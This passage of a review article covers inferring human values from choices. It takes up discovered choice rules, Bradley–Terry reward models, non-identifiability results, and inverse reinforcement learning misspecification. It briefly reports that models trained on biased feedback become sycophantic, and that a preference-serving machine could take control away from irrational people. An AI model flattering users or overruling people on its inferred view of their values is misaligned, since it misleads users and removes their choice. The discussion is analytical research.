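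On 1,462 new problems, the model's typical error was 12 percentage points, about the same as for two versions trained to predict without reasoning. Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, compared its reasoning with the original model's and found it more reasonable 61.5 percent of the time. This comparison measures plausibility, so to test whether the reasoning affects the predictions, Zhu and colleagues removed the final answers and had each model continue from the other's text.

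| Model making the prediction | Typical error with its own reasoning | Typical error with the other model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26 points | 15 points |
| After training | 12 points | 26 points |

Most of the improvement transfers with the text, so the text clearly contributes to the prediction, but the reasons it gives may not matter. Zhu and colleagues removed only the formatted answer at the end, and the reasoning itself commonly includes a step that arrives at a final prediction. Some texts may therefore still contain the predicted number in their prose. A stricter test would delete such estimates, reverse a single reason (such as a claim that people will avoid the loss), and check whether the prediction changes in the expected direction.

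Zhu and colleagues also asked the versions trained without reasoning to explain their predictions, and gave those explanations to the original model. The original model's error stayed at 27 to 28 points. These versions predict people's choices well, but their explanations contain little of whatever makes their predictions accurate.

Even an explanation that drives the prediction may be wrong about people. Zhu and colleagues checked this with invented data in which choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each gamble had. The retrained model predicted those choices to within about 3 points on average. Yet a dislike of complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the reasons in its explanations, so most of those reasons had no role in the data. When the invented people always picked the gamble with the higher expected value, the model's explanations still sometimes included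 risk aversion. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the prompt, which asks about human choices, is partly responsible.

This weakens Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behavior. They based it on the model's explanations of real choices, which mentioned expected value and risk aversion most often. Because the model also cites risk aversion when there is none, its explanations can't show how important risk aversion is. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of training probably brings out theories the language model has already learned and is unlikely to produce a new one. The model's explanations are best treated as suggestions, to be turned into explicit rules and tested like any others.

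### Whether an explanation needs someone who understands it

Kasenberg and colleagues call understanding, not prediction or control, the fundamental goal of basic science. De Regt goes further and requires theories to be intelligible to scientists. On this view, a program too complicated for anyone to follow can't explain behavior, however well it predicts the results of new experiments.

The opposing view is that an explanation states what depends on what, and those dependencies don't change when someone learns to follow the explanation. Replacing a softmax with a straight line helps people work out predictions, but it doesn't change how anyone's choices depend on the payoffs. If intelligibility were part of explanation, a rule could begin to explain people's behavior because someone found a clearer way to write it. It could also explain the behavior to an expert but not to a student. Testing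 a rule doesn't strictly require understanding it either, since AutoCog designs experiments by simulating its theories.

The second view is the more convincing account of what makes a rule explanatory. A 500-line program that correctly predicted what happens when the validities, payoffs and instructions change would explain choices in Woodward's sense, even if nobody could follow it. But understanding still matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the program, because experiments cover only the changes that someone thought to make. A reader who understands take-the-best can see that it will be sensitive to the order of the experts' validities, and can check that order before using the rule somewhere new. If nobody understands a program, each new kind of change needs its own experiment.

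## Using a discovered rule to infer what people value

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from the choices it observes them make. To do this, it needs an observation model, which gives the probability of each choice for someone with particular values in a particular situation. Discovered rules are natural candidates because they often predict choices better than hand-written ones, but a rule can predict every choice correctly without separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

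### From choices back to values

Let v stand for a person's values and e for the way they turn values into choices, including any systematic errors. Bayes' rule then gives

P(v, e | choices) ∝ P(choices | v, e) × P(v, e)

The first factor on the right is the observation model. The second is the prior, which is how plausible each combination of values and errors was before anyone saw the choices.

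Most current systems fix e in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of answers, usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is a score that the system learns and treats as the value of an answer. This is the softmax rule for two options with β = 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call this formula the binary logit model. Rawat (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that economists and machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from sequences of choices arrived at the same softmax. It is still the usual assumption in new work, such as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026).

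The model treats every choice of the worse answer as random noise. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is correct, the system concludes that the agreeing answer is worth 0.41 more. But if raters have a bias b toward agreement, the choices determine only a sum:

r(agreeing) − r(correct) + b = 0.41

With b = 1, the correct answer is worth 0.59 more. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that language models predictably become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, when feedback favors agreement and the system's model of human preferences is too simple.

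A discovered rule might describe raters better than a softmax does, but the search scores candidates on P(choice | situation), where v and e don't appear separately. In this example, the rule would supply the 0.41 but not how to divide it between v and e.

### The same choice with opposite advice

Suppose a person takes a sure $45 over a 50 percent chance of $100. They may value money in proportion to its amount but treat a probability of 0.5 as if it were 0.42. The gamble feels worth $42 to them, but it is worth $50 on average, so a system that corrects for the error should give them the gamble. Alternatively, they may treat the probability correctly and value an amount x at x^0.8. The sure sum is worth 21.0 to them and the gamble 19.9, so the system should give them the $45.

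More choices between gambles with a single prize won't distinguish someone who values money as x^0.8 from someone who values it linearly but treats every probability p as p^1.25. Both find a chance p of winning X exactly as good as a sure p^1.25 × X (0.42X when p = 0.5), so they agree on every such choice.

Gambles with two prizes can distinguish the two descriptions. The person with the curved values finds an even chance of $100 or $50 as good as a sure $74. If the other person applies the weight of 0.42 to the extra $50, they find it as good as a sure $71. A choice between this gamble and a sure $73 would therefore show which description fits. So far this is the familiar problem of identifying parameters, and a better experiment solves it.

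The person may instead care about money linearly but perceive amounts in a compressed way, so that $100 seems only 1.74 times as large as $50. This account gives the same formula, x^0.8, so it predicts the same choices as the curved values in every gamble, and no experiment on choices can rule it out.

| Account of the choice | Value of the sure $45 | Value of the gamble | What the person should get |
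|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values, 0.5 treated as 0.42 | 45 | Feels like 42, is 50 | The gamble |
| Values of x^0.8, no error | 21.0 | 19.9 | The sure $45 |
| Linear values, amounts perceived as x^0.8 | Feels like 21.0, is 45 | Feels like 19.9, is 50 | The gamble |

If a search returned a rule containing x^0.8, its held-out score, description length and transfer error would be the same whether the curve reflected people's tastes or their misperception of x. Both accounts give the choices the same probability, so by Bayes' rule, observing those choices doesn't change the odds between them.

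The advice then depends on the prior. If the curve is a misperception, taking the sure sum costs the person $5 on average. If it is a taste, taking the gamble costs them about $3, because the gamble is worth only $42 to them. A system that minimizes the expected loss in dollars will choose the gamble if it gives misperception a probability above about 37 percent, and observing more choices will never change that probability.

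### The non-identifiability theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behavior is compatible with any values if nothing is assumed about the link between them. They call this link a planner. It takes a reward function, which specifies how much a person values each action in each situation, and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy for every reward function.

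The theorem assumes that the system is given what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. Armstrong and Mindermann combine it with an earlier result to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behavior makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

A planner that ignores what people want seems contrived, and one might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They consider three absurd accounts that fit any behavior:

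| What the person values | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By a fixed policy that ignores their values |
| Doing exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Avoiding exactly what they do | As badly as possible |

An account's simplicity is measured here by the length of the shortest program that describes its planner and reward function together. Any such program also determines the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior alone. Adding a few lines to that description produces any of the absurd accounts, so they are about as simple as an account can be.

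A realistic account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify what counts as a bias and how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but leave it as a conjecture. They do prove that simplicity can't distinguish the realistic account from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always chooses what is worst by their own standards. The mirror image needs only a few extra symbols to reverse the signs of the person's wants and of their rule for choosing.

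These results hold for programming languages in which such basic operations are short. The problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length. It also remains if we require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, because we can use one absurd account in some situations and a different one in the rest.

Despite the theorem, nobody believes absurd accounts such as the one in which people try to get what they hate. But the reason for rejecting that account has to come from something other than simplicity or the choices people make.

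### Assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a system needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's values or rationality that observation alone can't establish. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument. A system that counts every such violation as an error assumes that one side of this dispute is right.

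Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, propose three assumptions that could narrow the possibilities:

- People plan in the same way in similar tasks.
- They come close to doing what is best for them.
- The system knows what they are trying to achieve in some of the tasks.

Experimenters can arrange the last of these by paying people to reach a stated goal. If someone loses money in a task where only money is at stake, they probably made an error. The system can then correct for the same error in tasks where the goal is unknown, if people make it there too.

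The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a person with ordinary expected-utility preferences would, at every level of wealth, turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Almost nobody is that cautious, so caution about small sums probably doesn't come from money mattering less as people get richer. It could still come from another kind of preference, such as a dislike of disappointment.

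Evidence about mental steps also helps, within limits. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a full house that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has two particular cards. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob to win, because she is trying to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has those cards. Seeing her algorithm could show which explanation is right, but only if variables such as "probability of winning" represent what they are named after. A discovered program with a variable called "utility" has the same problem, and so would a reading of the steps in Alice's brain.

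Changing what happens to people can reveal some errors. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who tries several options and learns which work best, while an observer sees only the user's actions. Suppose the user recognizes 80 percent of successes and mistakes 10 percent of failures for successes. An option that works half the time then seems to work 45 percent of the time. A user who perceives outcomes accurately, and for whom the option works 45 percent of the time, will behave the same way. They prove that no method based on actions alone can tell such users apart better than a coin flip. This result doesn't apply to laboratory experiments, where researchers can also see the outcomes.

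The observer can deal better with confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news about an option they already trust. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it but a strongly biased one will not. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are needed to tell the two apart at a chosen error rate. The test can't distinguish an unbiased user from one who misses some successes but registers every failure, because both abandon the option. It also requires deliberately causing failures for the user.

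The same study gives a reason not to infer values from a stable habit. A user with confirmation bias may settle on a worse option and never leave it.

### Whether diminishing returns is a taste or a misperception

In the rule found by Jagadish and colleagues, each extra rating point adds less value than the one before. In the earlier comparison of A = [5, 0, 0, 0] with B = [1, 1, 2, 2], this rule favored B and the weighted sum favored A. If the fifth point really matters less to a shopper than the first, a system should recommend B. If all points matter equally but the shopper notices the difference between 4 and 5 less clearly than the one between 0 and 1, it should recommend A.

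The curve could also reflect a belief that an expert who gives a 5 rather than a 4 is reporting only a small improvement in quality. If that belief is correct, the curve reflects neither a taste nor an error. This explanation is fairly plausible here because participants judged which of two fictitious products was better and would never own either one.

Experiments could separate the three explanations by changing the task:

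| Change to the task | Taste | Misperception | Belief about the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a fixed sum for each rating point of the chosen product | Curve disappears | Curve remains | Curve disappears |
| Show ratings as bars with clearly marked, equal steps | Curve remains | Curve shrinks | Curve remains |
| Explain that each point means one more year of product life | Curve remains | Curve remains | Curve disappears |

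Nobody seems to have run these tests on the rule yet. The tests would also need normative assumptions. The payment test assumes that people want the money and value small sums about linearly, and the test with bars assumes that people choose more in line with their values when they can see the ratings better. Most people would accept these assumptions more readily than the assumption that every choice is correct.

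### What a wrong observation model costs

Even a good observation model will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much its errors distort the inferred values. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behavior. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited.

| Assumed model | To learn which actions are best | To learn the full ranking of policies |
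|---|---|---|
| People always take a best action | Tolerates no error in the model | Fails even if the model is correct |
| Softmax | Works if people take the best action most often and every action sometimes | Works if only β is wrong |

The softmax model therefore still works when choices are noisy, as long as the best action remains the most common one. Noisy data from online workers are not a serious threat here, since extra guessing alone doesn't change which option people favor. But the condition fails when someone usually takes the sure $45 even though the gamble would be better for them, and the system will then learn the wrong preference however much data it collects.

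A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. The discount factor is how much a reward at the next step counts compared with one now. For someone with a factor of 0.9, losing 900 now and gaining 1,000 at the next step cancel out, so such a pair doesn't affect what they do. If a system assumes a factor of 0.91, a different pair cancels out, such as losing 910 and then gaining 1,000, and the system may include that pair in the reward function it infers. At the person's actual factor of 0.9, that pair is a net loss of 10, and larger pairs of this kind can outweigh everything they care about.

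A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred values, though Skalse and Abate expected only a small one in 2022. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measure the distance between two reward functions from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, no method based on a standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true of small errors about how actions affect the world.

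They also prove that no continuous model, including softmax, is guaranteed to be robust to small errors in the predicted behavior. For example, someone who picks A 50.5 percent of the time slightly prefers A, and someone who picks it 49.5 percent of the time slightly prefers B. An error of one percentage point can make one look like the other, and the distance measure counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong preferences are. The mistake may do little harm if both people hardly care, but people who care a lot and choose carelessly also pick each option about half the time.

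Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find that a tiny error can ruin the inferred values, but the proof alters the person's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

average squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

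The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks as the values change. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

They then tested the idea on a game in which players land a spacecraft. They trained a network on ten people's play to imitate human players, who tended to misjudge gravity. They mixed this network's behavior with near-optimal play in different proportions and used each mixture as the observation model. The larger the human-like share of the mixture, the more accurately the system inferred where the player was trying to land. This is encouraging, but the mixtures approached the true behavior by design, and a search that improves its predictions might not approach it in the same way.

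Both sets of results are correct under their assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of values fits the data best, which excludes the ambiguity behind many of Skalse and Abate's examples. This assumption is more plausible when people choose between products, where a few numbers describe what someone wants, than when they make long plans. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. Neither analysis helps determine whether a curve reflects a taste or a misperception, a question Hong and colleagues set aside by assuming a unique answer.

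### When better prediction gives worse values

A system could also learn the errors from data instead of assuming them, as Shah and colleagues tried in 2019. They simulated agents moving through small mazes with rewards and penalties. Some planned optimally, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or underconfident, or gave in to nearby temptations. Each type also had a noisy version. A neural network served as the planner. After inferring an agent's rewards, the system planned its own route. Its score was the share of the best possible reward that this route earned, measured by the agent's true rewards.

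| How the system modeled the agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent | Reward earned, optimal agent | Reward earned, average of 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planning formula | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |
| Learned with the rewards, starting from optimal planning | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Network trained on optimal planning | 61.3% | 87.3% | 67.0% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
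| Network trained on softmax planning | 59.8% | 73.9% | 79.7% |
| Learned with the rewards, no starting assumption | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The system that predicted actions best earned almost no reward. Because it could adjust the planner and the rewards together, it found a combination that matched the agent's behavior but not the agent's goals, which the theorem shows can happen. The exact formula predicted actions worst and earned the most reward, partly because several actions are often equally good and a prediction of one counts as wrong when the agent takes another. A value learner that chose its observation model by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one in the table that earned the least reward.

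The exact formula assumes an optimal agent, but it still earned between 87.5 and 98.9 percent with the five noiseless biased agents. It failed with some of the noisy agents, earning only 8.7 percent with the noisy version of the optimal one. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a softmax hurt inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a shortsighted agent takes a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one farther away. Assuming a softmax leads to the inference that the agent doesn't value the distant reward much more than the nearby one.

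These studies used simple tasks and mostly simulated agents. Today's networks would probably plan better than the 2019 network, which could close some of the gap between the learned planners and the exact formula. But a better network would not remove the ambiguity that caused the system without a starting assumption to fail.

### What researchers have tried since

As of December 2026, no published system appears to use a discovered rule of human choice as its observation model. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It uses a language model to run an evolutionary search over programs, as the searches for models of behavior do, but each program is a reward function, learned from expert demonstrations of tasks such as controlling simulated robots and using a phone. The search therefore discovers what the expert wants rather than how people's wants lead to flawed choices.

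*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the observation model less rigid without a search, by dropping the assumption that people already act almost optimally. Its example is a service that recommends movies to someone still finding out what they like. A discovered model of reward learning could help there because it describes how expectations change with experience, but we would still need evidence about which changes are errors.

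*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the fixed β with one that changes when a language model detects signs of bias in a person's feedback. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. Lowering β gives a suspect judgment less influence, which limits the bias's effect on the learned reward but doesn't show what the person would have preferred without the bias. The paper also warns that letting a language model decide what is true, despite what people explicitly say, risks paternalism.

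### What a rule must pass before use

Kwon and colleagues check their discovered models for identifiable parameters, for predictions that don't depend on later events, and for links to measures of personality and ability. A rule that passes is a better candidate than one chosen for fit alone, but none of these checks concerns the division between values and errors. Value learning adds requirements of its own:

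| Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The rule has a separate place for values | Write down which terms are values, beliefs, errors and noise, with evidence for each that doesn't come from the same choices |
| It recovers known goals | Pay people for a goal, hide the goal from the system, and compare its inference with one based on a softmax |
| The advice survives rival rules | Infer values under every rule that fits about equally well, and count how often the recommendation changes |
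| It holds for individuals | Fit and test it on many choices by the same person |
| It describes the situation as the person saw it | Check which options they considered, what they knew, and how they weighed the future |
| People can reject its corrections | Show them what they chose, what the system recommends and why |

Recovering known goals matters most, because it tests values directly. In the maze study, this test would have rejected the system that predicted best.

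For rating tasks, a system can already check its recommendations against rival rules. Several mechanisms predict people's choices between rated products about equally well, and the system could compute its recommendation under each, treating the curve first as a preference and then as an error. The system should ask the person if the recommendations differ, since there is no need to determine which mechanism is right when they all agree.

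The check on individuals is necessary because a smooth curve can describe a group even when no member's own curve is smooth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the related point that pooling comparisons from many raters doesn't produce a neutral human preference, since the resulting score also depends on who took part and how the method combines their answers.

The last requirement limits how much harm a wrong division can do. A system that treats part of someone's behavior as error has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a machine that best served people's inferred preferences would take control away from anyone irrational. Someone who sees that the system would replace a sure $45 with a gamble can at least say that they prefer certainty.

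### When an opaque predictor is enough

Predicting or imitating what people do doesn't require separating their values from their errors. A shop that wants to know which product will sell needs only the probability of each choice. A model like Centaur can provide that, as long as the new situations resemble the ones on which it has been accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise say that the inferred preferences don't have to be the person's real ones when a system only imitates behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a learned reward function is usually preferable to imitation when the system has to do better than people, work in new environments or be interpretable.

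An opaque model could serve as an observation model if its inputs included the person's goal. The maze planner that learned from tasks with known rewards was a neural network with an approximate planning method built in, and it gave the best average result in the table. Centaur has no such structure, and it would also need training and testing on people whose goals are known. Researchers could state a goal in its instructions, but the similar models that Oh and Gobet tested kept most of their advantage over guessing when the instructions were removed. Before relying on such a model, researchers would have to show that changing the stated goal changes its predictions in the same way it changes people's choices.
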